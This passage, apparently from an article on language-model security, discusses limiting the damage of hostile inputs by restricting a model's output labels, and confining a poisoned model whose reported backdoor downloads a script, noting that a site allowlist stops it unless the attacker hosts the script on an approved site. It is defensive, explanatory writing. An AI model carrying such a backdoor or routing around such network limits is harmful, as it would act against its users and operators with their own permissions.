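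An operator can combine the two approaches by also restricting the model's output. If the program that receives a label accepts only "favourable" or "unfavourable", a hostile film review can at worst cause the wrong label.

A poisoned model is harder to confine, because it leaves the sandbox when training ends and then runs with its users' permissions. Taken literally, David C's rule would give almost no privileges to any model trained on the public web, since anyone could have written part of its data. Few companies would accept that for a coding agent. A narrower limit can still stop a particular attack. Hu and colleagues' backdoor has to download a script, so it would fail on a machine that can connect only to a short list of approved sites, unless the attacker can publish the script on one of them.
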